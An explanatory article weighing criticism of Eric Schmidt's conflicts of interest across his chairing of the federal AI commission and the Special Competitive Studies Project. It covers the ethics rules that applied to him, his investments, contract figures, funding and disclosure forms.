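# Criticism of the Special Competitive Studies Project over Eric Schmidt's conflicts of interest

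## Schmidt's advisory posts and the ethics rules that applied to them

Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and has advised the US government on technology for much of the time since. He chaired a Pentagon advisory board and then the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal body that urged Congress to spend far more on AI. When the commission closed in 2021, he founded and funded a private group, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to continue its work. Over the same years he held investments in companies that could gain from such spending. Critics call this a conflict of interest, meaning that an adviser has a financial stake in the outcome, whether or not the stake changes what they do. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022), in a letter to the defense secretary, called the conflict "clear." John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information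 Center (EPIC), a privacy group, told Northrop (2022), in *The Bridge Builder*, that so much federal AI policy should not rest with one person who has "a vested interest." Schmidt's spokesperson replied that his charitable work complies with "all applicable legal and ethical requirements." Warren's complaint was about the federal posts, but SCSP is part of the dispute because many of the same people now do similar work there under fewer rules.

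### From Google to SCSP

Schmidt kept ties to Google long after he stepped down as chief executive. According to the Computer History Museum's *Eric E. Schmidt*, he was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, from 2015 to 2018 and its technical adviser from 2018 to 2020. He kept his shares when he left, and in June 2022 Northrop put his Alphabet stock at about $5.3 billion.

Schmidt's Pentagon work overlapped with his work for Alphabet. In 2016 Ash Carter, then defense secretary, asked him to be the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on adopting new technology. Schmidt at first refused, saying he lacked military expertise, but later agreed. He chaired the board until 2020, toured more than 100 military bases and heard briefings from senior Pentagon leaders.

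Congress created NSCAI through the defense authorization act for 2019, and Schmidt chaired it until 2021. It was designed to give industry a large role, and its fifteen commissioners included Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle. Their final report, published in March 2021, ran to about 750 pages and mentioned China more than 600 times. The commissioners recommended $32 billion a year in non-defense federal funding for AI research, along with $8 billion a year from the Defense Department. They also drafted legislation, and Northrop reported that 54 pieces of it had become law by June 2022. That record, which few advisory reports match, is part of why Schmidt's investments drew attention.

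Schmidt launched SCSP on 5 October 2021. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) gave its purpose as recommending ways to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness in AI and other emerging technologies. Its model was a study project that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. The board included Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who had led NSCAI alongside Schmidt; Michèle Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, both former national security officials; and Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. Ylli Bajraktari, NSCAI's executive director, became chief executive.

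Much of the commission's staff moved with them. Of the 24 executives and staff members on SCSP's team page in December 2025, 15 had worked for the commission. Michael Lueptow, its general counsel, became SCSP's legal director. Angela Ponmakha, who had been responsible for the commission's compliance with federal advisory-committee law, became SCSP's chief of staff. SCSP's *Who We Are* still listed both in those jobs in August 2026.

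Schmidt chaired SCSP until at least the end of 2025 and probably still does, but his position in late 2026 is unconfirmed. SCSP listed him as chair in December 2025, and the Aspen Security Forum's *Eric Schmidt*, an undated biography that was online in July 2026, gives him the same title. 凤凰网's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a user-uploaded Chinese news item from June 2026, describes him as a former chair but gives no source for this. *Eric Schmidt* (2026), a biography from the Milken Institute, a think tank, credits him with founding SCSP but gives him no current title there, which fits either account.

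### What federal advisers may and may not do

The government often wants advice from people who intend to keep their outside careers, so it takes them on as special government employees, a status for temporary or part-time service of no more than 130 days in any 365. These advisers work under more flexible ethics requirements than regular staff, and private employers may keep paying them, according to a later letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). Warren also noted that the Defense Department gives this status to all members of its advisory committees. An adviser with large investments is therefore an ordinary case, and the rules govern how the adviser handles those investments.

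The main rule is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208. It applies to special government employees as well as regular ones, and it covers advice and recommendations as well as decisions. An adviser commits an offense by taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter while knowing that he has a financial interest in it. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or an outside employer count as his own. In 2022 the penalties were up to five years in prison, or a civil fine of up to $110,107 for each violation.

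The statute's reach depends heavily on the term "particular matter." Under the government's ethics regulations, the term covers a contract or a regulation aimed at a single industry, but not a broad policy choice that affects a large and diverse group of people. An adviser who owned part of a company would plainly fall under the statute by telling the Pentagon to buy that company's software. Advising Congress to double federal spending on AI research is much closer to broad policy, even though AI companies and their investors may benefit. A person can therefore own a large AI portfolio, argue for more public money for AI, and still be some way from the conduct that the statute makes a crime.

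Ethics officials can apply the statute only if they know what an adviser owns. Committee members normally report their assets and outside positions on a confidential form, which those officials review. An investment can be on file with the government for years before any outsider connects it with the adviser's work, so reports that Schmidt did not publicly disclose an investment do not mean that he hid it from the government. This confidentiality is lawful, but it is one of the critics' main complaints.

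Officials have several ways to deal with a conflict of interest. Recusal means the adviser takes no part in the discussion or decision. The Defense Department asks its committee members to sign a statement disqualifying themselves from particular matters that may affect their reported interests. Divestment means selling the asset, which removes the conflict but can cost the adviser a great deal. A waiver lets the adviser keep the asset and still take part. For a member of an advisory committee, the official who made the appointment certifies in writing that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict, and the agency must give a copy of the waiver to anyone who asks.

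The 2025 dispute over David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, shows the effect. In a March memo quoted by The Lever, the White House counsel cleared him to work on "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, where he had holdings. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar, objected in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) that such waivers amount to a promise not to prosecute. Sacks answered that the Office of Government Ethics had approved them and that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments.

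Warren asked the Pentagon whether it had issued Schmidt any waivers, and whether anyone had advised him to recuse himself or sell holdings. These questions were the right ones because an outsider who knows only that an adviser owned shares in a contractor cannot tell whether the adviser ignored the conflict, stayed out of the relevant discussions or received written permission to take part.

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 out of concern that outside advisory bodies lacked adequate oversight. A committee under the Act must announce its meetings in advance, hold them in public unless it has a legal ground for closing them, such as classified material, keep minutes, and release the papers its members worked from. The Act covered both the Defense Innovation Board and NSCAI, though a court confirmed this for NSCAI only after EPIC sued. The agency in charge must also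 have members' interests reviewed for conflicts, but it does not have to publish the findings. Warren's reform bill would require agencies to post ethics and recusal information for each committee member, and it would hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal staff.

### What changed when the work became private

Nearly all of these duties apply only to federal officials and federal committees. The chair of a private nonprofit is not a government employee, so 18 U.S.C. 208 does not apply to the advice he gives in that role. He files no confidential report with an ethics official and needs no waiver. The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups that the government sets up or uses for advice, not a private organization that writes recommendations on its own initiative and sends them to Congress. SCSP chooses to hold open events and publish its reports, but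 outsiders cannot demand its minutes as EPIC demanded the commission's. Lueptow and Ponmakha, who handled these obligations for the commission, now work for SCSP.

None of this is improper in itself. Think tanks across the political spectrum work the same way, and a law requiring them to disclose their chairs' investments would raise free-speech problems that do not arise for a federal commission. In practice, anyone who wants to know whether SCSP's chair has a stake in one of its recommendations must rely on what he and SCSP choose to publish and what reporters can find.

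Charity law still restricts self-dealing. A charity may not pass its income or assets to insiders, and the tax authorities can impose penalty taxes on improper transactions with them. A charity that overpaid for its founder's shares, for example, would break these rules. But the rules do not fit the complaint against Schmidt well. If a charity publishes a report calling for more public spending on AI, Congress agrees, and a company in which the founder has separately invested wins a contract, no money has passed from the charity to the founder. Many charities adopt stricter conflict-of-interest policies, but federal tax law does not require them to.

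The House of Representatives also requires anyone who testifies in a non-governmental capacity to file a disclosure form. The form covers federal grants and contracts and foreign-government payments connected with the subject of the hearing, as well as positions of trust, such as directorships, in organizations with an interest in that subject. Schmidt has testified as SCSP's chair, the title given in two House witness biographies, *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023) and *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025). The form does not require witnesses to list their shareholdings, which are what the critics mostly want to see.

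Schmidt returned to federal advising in 2023, when, according to his website, he joined the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created. Any ethics rules that bind him there cover that commission's work but not SCSP's.

### Interest, appearance, breach and influence

The claims made against Schmidt vary widely in strength. The easiest to establish is that he had a financial interest. He held billions of dollars in Alphabet stock, which gave him a stake in how much the government spent on AI, whatever his motives were.

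An appearance of a conflict exists when the circumstances would lead a reasonable observer to doubt an adviser's impartiality, even if the adviser breaks no law. An episode from the Defense Innovation Board fits this description. Roma Laster, the Pentagon official who handled conflict-of-interest issues for the board, complained about a briefing. By her account, Schmidt asked which cloud provider a project used and, on hearing that it was Amazon, asked whether the team had ever considered another. Google sells a competing service. Any technology adviser might ask this question, but a Google executive might also ask it to benefit the company. Northrop, who retold the story from ProPublica's reporting, found no evidence that Google received preferential treatment in contracts because of Schmidt.

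To show that Schmidt broke a rule, a critic would also have to establish that he participated personally and substantially in a particular matter, that he knew he had a financial interest in it, and that no waiver or exemption applied. Warren listed the criminal penalties in her letter but did not allege that Schmidt had incurred them. She explicitly criticized the Defense Department's compliance, writing that it "may not have adequately followed" the conflict rules. The spokesperson's reply about legal and ethical requirements addresses only claims of rule-breaking, and it refers to Schmidt's charitable efforts rather than his service on federal boards. Even proof that he complied with the law would not remove his financial interest or the appearance of a conflict.

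The hardest claim to prove is that Schmidt's financial interests changed his advice, because that requires knowing what he would have recommended if he had no investments. He explained his views differently in the SCSP announcement, recalling that federal grants had helped pay for his graduate research in computer science and saying that his two government posts had convinced him that the country must compete in new ways. He could sincerely believe in public research money while owning investments that benefit from it, and his public statements alone can't show which influenced his advice. Better evidence would be a recommendation that favored his own companies over their rivals, or a draft changed at his request in a way that benefited him financially. Fourteen other members also worked on the commission's report, which makes it harder to trace its conclusions to one man's investments, though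 Jassy's and Catz's companies were selling cloud services to the government.

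## Investments held while he chaired the federal AI commission

Schmidt's critics describe a chain of events in which the commission recommends more spending on AI, Congress provides the money, federal agencies use it to buy AI products, and companies that Schmidt has invested in make some of the sales. Warren set out this argument in her December 2022 letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, drawing on reports by CNBC and Protocol, a technology news site. There is good evidence that the commission influenced Congress and that companies in Schmidt's portfolio sold to the government, but the evidence that the commission's advice led to those sales is much weaker.

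### From the commission's advice to Congress's money

Warren argued that the commission's recommendations could direct public funds to AI companies, in which Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion. She based this on the commission's wish for federal spending on non-defense AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and on the $75 million that the Senate's version of the fiscal 2023 defense bill added to carry out the commission's recommendations.

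These figures are hard to combine. The $2 billion includes the partners' money as well as Schmidt's, and Warren does not say how much of it went to companies that sell to the government. The $75 million appeared in one chamber's bill in July 2022, months after the commission had closed, and is a small fraction of the $32 billion target. The Biden administration also requested far less than the target, $1.7 billion for civilian AI research and development for 2022, according to *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC (Winters, 2022). Warren quotes Schmidt as claiming a larger effect, that the commission helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion."

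Emails that EPIC obtained show that the commission worked closely with Congress. *Request for the extension of the Commission's mandate* (Schmidt and Bajraktari, 2019) and the messages released with it discuss two spending bills. In April 2019 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate minority leader, sent Schmidt a draft that would have authorized $100 billion over five years for a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation. Schmidt asked Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, for a reply he could send, and wrote, "Lets see if we can help them with priorities." A week later a fellow commissioner, Jason Matheny, told the group about a separate $2.2 billion AI bill. Schmidt suggested "a strong statement of support," subject to discussion. In June he and his vice chairman, Robert Work, called Senate aides "our most important customer" when thanking them for hosting a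 staff briefing.

Congress had created the commission to give advice, and Schumer had asked for Schmidt's opinion, so the contact is unremarkable. Much of the money would also have gone to places where Schmidt had no obvious stake. The $2.2 billion bill assigned $500 million to universities through the National Science Foundation and $1.5 billion to universities and national laboratories through the Department of Energy. Schumer's draft also funded university research and scholarships, but it included support for start-up companies, which is closer to a venture investor's interests. Public research does benefit AI companies, because it trains people they can hire and produces ideas they can use, but it benefits their competitors in the same way.

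### Beacon, Duality and Rebellion

The three companies Warren names support her argument to different degrees. Beacon sells AI supply-chain software to businesses that ship freight. Schmidt invested in it personally and disclosed the investment to the government, but Warren says the public had only recently learned of the investment's connection to his advisory work. She mentions no federal contract with Beacon, so this example shows that Schmidt held an AI investment out of public view, but not whether his companies gained from government purchases.

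Duality Technologies received money from Innovation Endeavors, the venture capital firm that Schmidt co-founded, and won contracts with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research agency, while he chaired the commission. Warren gives no value for these contracts and does not allege that Schmidt or the commission had any part in awarding them.

The strongest example is Rebellion Defense, which makes AI software for the military. Innovation Endeavors invested in it, Winters describes Schmidt as an early and substantial investor, and Northrop listed him as a board member in June 2022. His role was already public in January 2021, when EPIC (2021) pointed to an *American Prospect* article about it. The commission was then preparing to recommend $8 billion a year for defense AI research and wider use of AI across the Pentagon. Schmidt's stake in a company whose business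 was selling AI to the Pentagon was a conflict of interest whether or not the company won any contracts.

### What "up to $950 million" meant

Warren wrote that the Air Force had selected Rebellion "to receive up to $950 million in contracts" for its Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), a network meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Northrop reported a $1.5 million Air Force contract in 2021. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a maximum and the second is the value of one contract.

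The $950 million was a ceiling on possible future orders, and the minimum award was $1,000. Under an "indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity" contract, the Air Force approves a group of companies, then places orders with some of them as needs arise. Bill Greenwalt, a defense acquisition expert, called such a contract "a hunting license" in Breaking Defense's *Air Force Slates Potential $950M For ABMS Tech From 28 Vendors* (2020). Rebellion joined on 4 November 2020 as one of 24 new companies, including Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. That brought the total to 93, according to C4ISRNET's *US Air Force awards ABMS contracts to another 24 vendors*.

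Accounts differ on whether the $950 million ceiling applied to each company or to all of them together. Air Force spokespeople told both publications that it applied to each vendor. But according to the contract announcement, reprinted in AFCEA's *Air Force Selects Firms for $950 Million JADC2 Capability Effort*, the 24 companies had "collectively" received contracts with that ceiling. Redwire, which joined later, also described the ceiling as shared, with no guaranteed orders, in Potomac Officers Club's *Redwire Wins Position in $950M IDIQ Deal for Air Force’s ABMS*.

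Rebellion had no realistic prospect of receiving $950 million under either reading. The Air Force planned to spend $3.3 billion on the whole system over five years, whereas paying 93 companies $950 million each would have cost about $88 billion. HigherGov's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, an undated page on a contract-data site, showed about $262 million committed in orders to all vendors, an average of less than $3 million for each of the 93 companies. Rebellion's $1.5 million contract would be in line with that average, though Northrop does not say whether it was an ABMS order.

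The dates are a bigger problem for the causal claim. Rebellion won its place four months before the commission published its final report in March 2021, and 20 months before the Senate bill with the extra $75 million. The commission had issued an interim report in November 2019, so its earlier work could in principle have encouraged the Air Force. But the ABMS program was already under way. Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Honeywell demonstrated equipment for it in December 2019, and the Air Force invited proposals from industry in February 2020. The $32 billion recommendation also doesn't fit this contract well, because it concerned non-defense research and Rebellion was selling to the military.

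The $1.5 million contract dates from 2021 and could have followed the final report, but no evidence connects the two. Northrop found no sign that any company in Schmidt's portfolio had received special treatment from the government, and the ABMS announcement described the awards as the result of "fair and open competition." Rebellion Defense has kept winning work since the commission closed, and announced a Navy contract for target-recognition software that it also described as competitively awarded.

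An SCSP spokesperson told Northrop that Schmidt and the other commissioners generally avoided talking about individual companies or contracts, and would recuse themselves if they believed there was a conflict. Schmidt's spokesperson complained that executives who "follow all conflict of interest rules" too often come under attack from people with "negative agendas." If SCSP's description is right, it largely addresses the suspicion that Schmidt steered the commission toward Rebellion, but not the complaint about overall spending, because the commissioners could recommend billions for AI without mentioning any company, and AI investors would still stand to gain.

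Schmidt was open about his tie to Google. At a commission conference in 2019, when he was still a technical adviser to Alphabet, he introduced a Google executive and a Pentagon AI official by saying he worked "with, and for, both of them." The audience laughed, and he added that he wanted to disclose his conflict of interest. Everyone in the room presumably knew about Google already, but far fewer people would have known about his investments in startups.

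### Roma Laster's complaint at the Pentagon

Warren also cited the older dispute between Schmidt and Roma Laster, the Defense Innovation Board's ethics official. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019) describes objections by Laster that went well beyond the cloud-computing briefing. The more serious clash was over board members' access to the department. In 2017 James Mattis, then defense secretary, gave them permission to travel anywhere in the department and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programs. Three members had ties to Google and two to United Technologies, a large defense contractor. Laster worried that the Pentagon could be accused of giving these vendors an unfair advantage, and she asked how she should carry out the arrangement.

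According to the grievance she later filed, Schmidt responded by threatening to go over her head to Mattis. Her boss told her Schmidt was a billionaire who "would never accept pushback, warnings or limits." She lost her role with the board in November 2017, and her grievance failed. A former defense official told the reporters that the Pentagon removed her for insisting on the rules. A supporter of Silicon Valley's role saw the episode as bureaucrats using rules to slow progress. The Pentagon denied that Mattis had expanded Schmidt's privileges, saying they were "no more and no less" than under the previous secretary. Mattis's former press secretary said all board members had full access because they needed it to do their job.

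The timing of a Google drone contract looks more troubling than anything Warren cites about Rebellion. In 2016 Schmidt toured an Air Force drone base in Nevada, where he watched dozens of people monitor video feeds and a visitor remarked that software could do most of the work. A little more than a year later, while Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Google won a $17 million subcontract on Project Maven, which used image recognition to identify drone targets. A person close to the board told Bandler and colleagues that Schmidt did not know about Google's involvement in Maven, and Schmidt has said that he had no part in the Pentagon's choice of Google. The company decided not to renew the contract after many of its employees objected.

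He urged Mattis to embrace cloud computing, which could also have benefited Google but would have helped its rivals too. By 2019, Amazon was the favorite to win the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract.

Laster's complaint is mainly useful as evidence about the Pentagon's safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Pentagon relied on officials like her to raise such conflicts, and by her account her superiors told her to stand down when she did. She lost her role before Congress created NSCAI, so her complaint is not evidence of how Schmidt behaved there.

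### Closed meetings and a 38-page disclosure

Outsiders could see little of NSCAI's early work, which makes SCSP's claim about recusals hard to check. According to EPIC's history of its lawsuit, the full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020, always in private. The commission also held more than 200 closed meetings with technology firms, defense contractors and others. EPIC began asking for records in February 2019 and sued that September.

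The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for EPIC twice. In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden held that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request existing records. In *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), decided on 1 June, he rejected the commission's argument that this law and the Federal Advisory Committee Act could not both apply to it, and ordered it to follow the advisory-committee law's rules on open meetings and records. The commission then filed a charter as an advisory committee, FedScoop reported, and held its first public meeting on 20 July. By then it had existed for well over a year and had sent Congress its interim report.

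These rulings were about openness, and neither found that Schmidt had a conflict of interest. Records released through the case in late 2020 showed that his ethics disclosure form ran to 38 pages, when such forms usually reach about a dozen at most, according to EPIC. Winters reported that the government withheld the form in full and that it was far longer than those of the other commissioners. The length suggests that Schmidt had many interests and reported them, but it does not show how many related to the commission's work.

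Public lists of Schmidt's holdings don't reliably show what he owned while he was advising Congress. The one Winters published in April 2022 includes a 20% stake in D. E. Shaw, a $60 billion hedge fund, and an investment in Abacus.AI, an AI startup. But it also includes SandboxAQ, an Alphabet spinoff that, according to Northrop, Schmidt didn't invest in until that year, after the commission had closed.

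Warren asked Austin ten questions and requested answers by 17 January 2023. She asked whether the Pentagon had received any information about Innovation Endeavors' investments in current or prospective defense contractors, whether it had referred any advisory-board conflicts to ethics officials or its inspector general, and whether anyone besides Laster had complained. She also asked what had changed after Austin suspended the Pentagon's advisory boards for a review in 2021. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon replied. The question about Innovation Endeavors is probably the most important, because that firm links Schmidt to both contractors in her letter.

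### The 2019 trip to China

*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, published in April 2024, makes a separate allegation about Schmidt's use of the commission's staff. Its publisher, the Tech Transparency Project, is a research group that has written several critical reports on him. The group obtained emails from September 2019 in which an employee of Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic company, asked the commission's director of research and analysis about people Schmidt might meet "on AI, in a personal capacity" during a trip to China that November. The employee copied Bajraktari. The research director answered the same day that they would be "happy to help out."

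The Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including writing a page about "interesting companies in Beijing," getting back in touch with earlier contacts in government, and suggesting subjects for Schmidt's conversations. The government redacted the recipients' names, so the emails show that the commission's staff agreed to help, but not how much work they did. The emails also do not show whom the staff recommended.

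Schmidt flew to China on 19 November, two weeks after the commission warned in its interim report about strategic competition with the country. He dined with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who had founded a venture firm that invests in Chinese AI. He also met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and appeared at a discussion with Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China. That year his foundation had invested in a fund tied to the Chinese investment firm Hillhouse, but the emails do not connect the trip to that investment.

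This allegation is closer to a specific breach of the rules than the complaints about AI spending. Justice Department guidance, as the Tech Transparency Project quotes it, bars special government employees from using public office for private gain and from asking subordinates to use official time for anything other than official duties. Schmidt's own employee described the engagements as personal, which makes them harder to defend as commission business. Still, the chair of a commission concerned with Chinese AI could have had good official reasons to meet these people, and staff could properly have helped him prepare. Establishing a breach would require knowing whether Schmidt directed or approved the request, and whether commission staff did the work on government time. SCSP declined to comment on the group's findings, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

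## SCSP's funding, its advice and Schmidt's holdings

Schmidt gave advice as a federal official at NSCAI and has since given it as chair of SCSP, which his family foundation funds. Critics still complain that he recommends public spending on technologies he has invested in. They now also complain that the foundation put money into Chinese AI.

### Who pays for SCSP and who controls it

SCSP operates under the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a private foundation in California. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, called SCSP a subsidiary of the fund and Schmidt its "major funder." The fund's tax return for 2021, *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), lists SCSP as one of the fund's charitable programs, with expenses of $2,046,073 that year, when SCSP launched.

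SCSP's budget then grew quickly. Granted AI, a website for grant seekers, lists a figure of $13.4 million without a year. This is probably what SCSP spent in 2022, its first full year, because the program descriptions beside the figure match those that Intellispect, another site that collects tax data, reproduces from the 2022 filing. It would be about 7% of the fund's total expenses that year.

Much of the money comes from the Schmidts. *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings, shows that the fund received about $872 million in contributions from 2021 through 2024. The 2021 return lists both Schmidts as major contributors and reports no new ones that year. It is unconfirmed whether SCSP has outside donors of its own.

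Schmidt is also the fund's president, an unpaid post that took an hour a week in 2021. That year the fund had three directors: Schmidt, his wife and Eric Braverman. Braverman left in August 2023, and the 2024 filing names only the Schmidts as directors. The fund's directors control the money. SCSP's board, which includes Robert Work and the other former officials, is advisory, though its members may well shape what SCSP publishes.

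The foundation pays SCSP's staff too. Ylli Bajraktari earned $579,500 in 2022, more than anyone else on its list of officers and top employees. Angela Ponmakha, the chief of staff, earned $371,658 in 2024. As a Pentagon employee, Roma Laster could challenge Schmidt, but anyone at SCSP who questioned his investments would be questioning the president of the foundation that pays them. A written conflict-of-interest policy would help, but it is unconfirmed whether SCSP has one that covers its chair's holdings.

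The foundation paid Hillspire, the Schmidts' family office, about $2.4 million in 2021 and $3.4 million in 2022. The 2021 payment was for legal, investment, accounting and other services. Tax law allows a foundation to pay insiders reasonable sums for some professional services, and the foundation stated that all its dealings with insiders in 2021 fell within the permitted exceptions. The payments covered services for the whole foundation, and nothing connects them to SCSP's advice.

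### The September 2022 report

SCSP released a report on 12 September 2022. Roll Call reported that SCSP's experts wanted the United States and its allies to make winning the technology competition with China their main strategic objective, and that they considered 2025 to 2030 the critical years. The report covered AI, quantum computing, networks, semiconductors, new forms of energy and biotechnology, and called for a new defense strategy.

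Schmidt joined the press briefing from a plane, having just spent 36 hours in Ukraine. According to the transcript, Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022), he complained that people in Washington thought the job was done once Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American semiconductor production. He called it "just the beginning." He also praised the Ukrainians' use of drones, cloud computing and satellite internet. Work called the rivalry with China "a competition that we simply must win."

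Schmidt had a stake in several of these fields. Three months earlier Northrop had reported his Alphabet shares, his board seat at Rebellion Defense and his new role as chairman of SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology. The size of his SandboxAQ investment is uncertain. Northrop put it at $1.5 billion, citing the data company PitchBook, but the Reuters story linked in the article described the startup's funding as "nine figures," or less than $1 billion.

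SCSP's advice overlaps with Schmidt's holdings, but an agenda this broad would overlap with the holdings of almost any large technology investor. The overlap is closer for SandboxAQ than for Alphabet because far fewer companies work on quantum technology than on AI, so each could expect a larger share of any new federal money.

The report drew criticism from John Pelissero, a government ethics scholar. He told the trade publication EE Times that anyone advising officials should disclose financial interests "present or future" that relate to their recommendations, and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ex-Google CEO Criticized After Release of China Report* reproduced his remarks. This goes well beyond what the law requires of a private nonprofit. It is also a modest request, since Schmidt could meet it by listing his relevant holdings in each report, without selling anything or staying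 silent.

A similar complaint followed in December, when Schmidt and Work published an article in *The Atlantic* about "Offset-X," a strategy that relied heavily on AI to restore American military superiority. Clifton (2022), in *AI weapons investors get an undisclosed advertorial in the Atlantic*, objected that the magazine had not told readers about a "huge potential conflict" of interest. Schmidt's venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, invested in military AI, and Work chaired SparkCognition Government Systems, which sold AI for national security. Responsible Statecraft (2022), which published Clifton's article, argued that the policies could benefit both men financially. The magazine shares the blame for the omission, but readers could easily have taken the two men for disinterested experts, since *The Atlantic* introduced Work by his former post as deputy defense secretary.

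### What the House disclosure form left out

Schmidt had to make a disclosure when he testified for SCSP before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in May 2023. He told the committee that AI was "at the center of this competition" with China.

In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, Schmidt reported no relevant federal grants or contracts for himself or SCSP, and no payments from foreign governments. He answered yes when asked whether he held a position at any organization with an interest in the hearing's subject. He wrote that he had "numerous investments," some held passively through funds managed by others, and that he was a director, officer or adviser of companies "including but not limited to" Hillspire, SandboxAQ, Civis Analytics and Rebellion Defense. He also named several charities, among them SCSP and its parent fund.

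The answer was useful because it showed the committee that a witness on competition with China had a formal role at a company selling AI to the American military. Schmidt also disclosed slightly more than the form required by volunteering that he had investments as well, when the question covered only positions.

But a member of Congress could not have used it to work out what Schmidt stood to gain, because he gave no values and did not identify the investments. He did not list Alphabet, presumably because he was by then only a shareholder. He did not list Innovation Endeavors either. The words "including but not limited to" leave open whether he held positions at other companies with an interest in the hearing.

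Another gap in the form bears on the dispute over China. One question covered money from "foreign adversaries," including companies at least 10% owned by the Chinese state, but only if it went to organizations that paid the witness more than $10,000 a year. The Schmidts' foundation pays him nothing, so he did not have to report any Chinese money it received. His answer, "None," was therefore consistent with the foundation's holding a Chinese investment.

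### The Hillhouse investment

In 2019, while Schmidt was chairing the federal commission, the foundation put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder Ltd, according to tax filings that the Tech Transparency Project examined. Gaoling was a feeder fund, which passes investors' money to a larger master fund, in this case one run by the Chinese private equity firm Hillhouse Capital. The master fund's investments included Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest technology companies. Hillhouse had also led a $55 million funding round for Yitu, whose facial recognition software Chinese police used, and had started a $150 million AI fund with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

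Two years later, the commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" in explaining the challenge facing the West. The foundation of Eric Schmidt, the commission's chair, was an investor in Hillhouse at the time, and the latest filing available in April 2024 still listed a position worth more than $16 million.

The holding was a small share of the foundation's assets. At nearly $17 million, it was about 2.9% of the $586 million the foundation had at the end of 2019, by ProPublica's figures. The later filing was probably the one for 2022, when assets had reached $1.12 billion and the holding's share had fallen to about 1.4%. Whether the foundation still has the holding is unconfirmed.

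The Tech Transparency Project inferred that SCSP "may be indirectly funded by the very Chinese AI companies" it considers a threat. This is possible but misleading. The foundation put money into Hillhouse and gets money back only if the investment pays out. Much of a private equity fund's payout comes from selling shares to other investors, rather than from the companies themselves. Dividends would come from the companies, but the foundation mixes them with the Schmidts' donations and the returns on its other investments.

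By a rough calculation, little of the position's income could reach SCSP. If the position earned 10% in a year, or $1.6 million, and the foundation spent all of it, that would cover less than 1% of the $186 million the foundation spent in 2022. If every program drew on this income in proportion to its budget, SCSP's share would be about $115,000 out of $13.4 million. The position's reported value was slightly lower in the later filing than in 2019, although it may have paid out money in between.

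A better criticism is that SCSP's parent had a financial interest in the success of companies that SCSP wants America to beat, and that Schmidt did not mention this when he warned Congress about them. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that another Schmidt foundation owned shares in the Chinese technology giants Alibaba and Tencent. Still, Schmidt cannot simply keep a foundation's gains, and the group's findings do not show that he chose the Hillhouse investment himself. SCSP declined to comment on the findings.

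### Drones, energy and the AI+ Expo

By 2025 Schmidt was running technology companies again as well as investing in them. He had started White Stork, a venture developing AI-guided military drones for use in Ukraine, and in March 2025 he became chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company. The next month he testified to the House as SCSP's chair, at a hearing on AI and its energy needs. His official witness biography, *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, covers his career at Google, his philanthropy, his government posts and SCSP, but does not mention Relativity, White Stork or any investment. What he listed on the disclosure form for that hearing, a separate document, is unconfirmed.

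Two months later he made a request more closely related to his own business than anything in the 2022 report. SCSP runs a free annual AI+ Expo in Washington, where companies show their products to officials, military officers and the public. Goldman, who attended in June 2025, found "soft lobbying" everywhere. Lockheed Martin staged demonstrations, OpenAI promoted a model that it had installed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Tesla showed its self-driving technology while Elon Musk was pressing lawmakers on rules for autonomous vehicles.

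In his keynote, Schmidt described the military he would build from scratch. One layer of drones would watch the ground from high altitude, and a second would bomb whatever the first found. He said that many American companies, many of them at the show, wanted to build such systems, and that he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to their industry.

Schmidt had a clear conflict of interest when he asked for public money for a specific industry in which he had his own company, at an event that his foundation's project had organized. His request is weaker evidence of self-dealing, because he named no company and White Stork's known work was for Ukraine. There is no confirmation that White Stork was seeking Pentagon contracts. He also had a non-financial reason for his view, because Ukraine's drones had impressed him when he visited in 2022.

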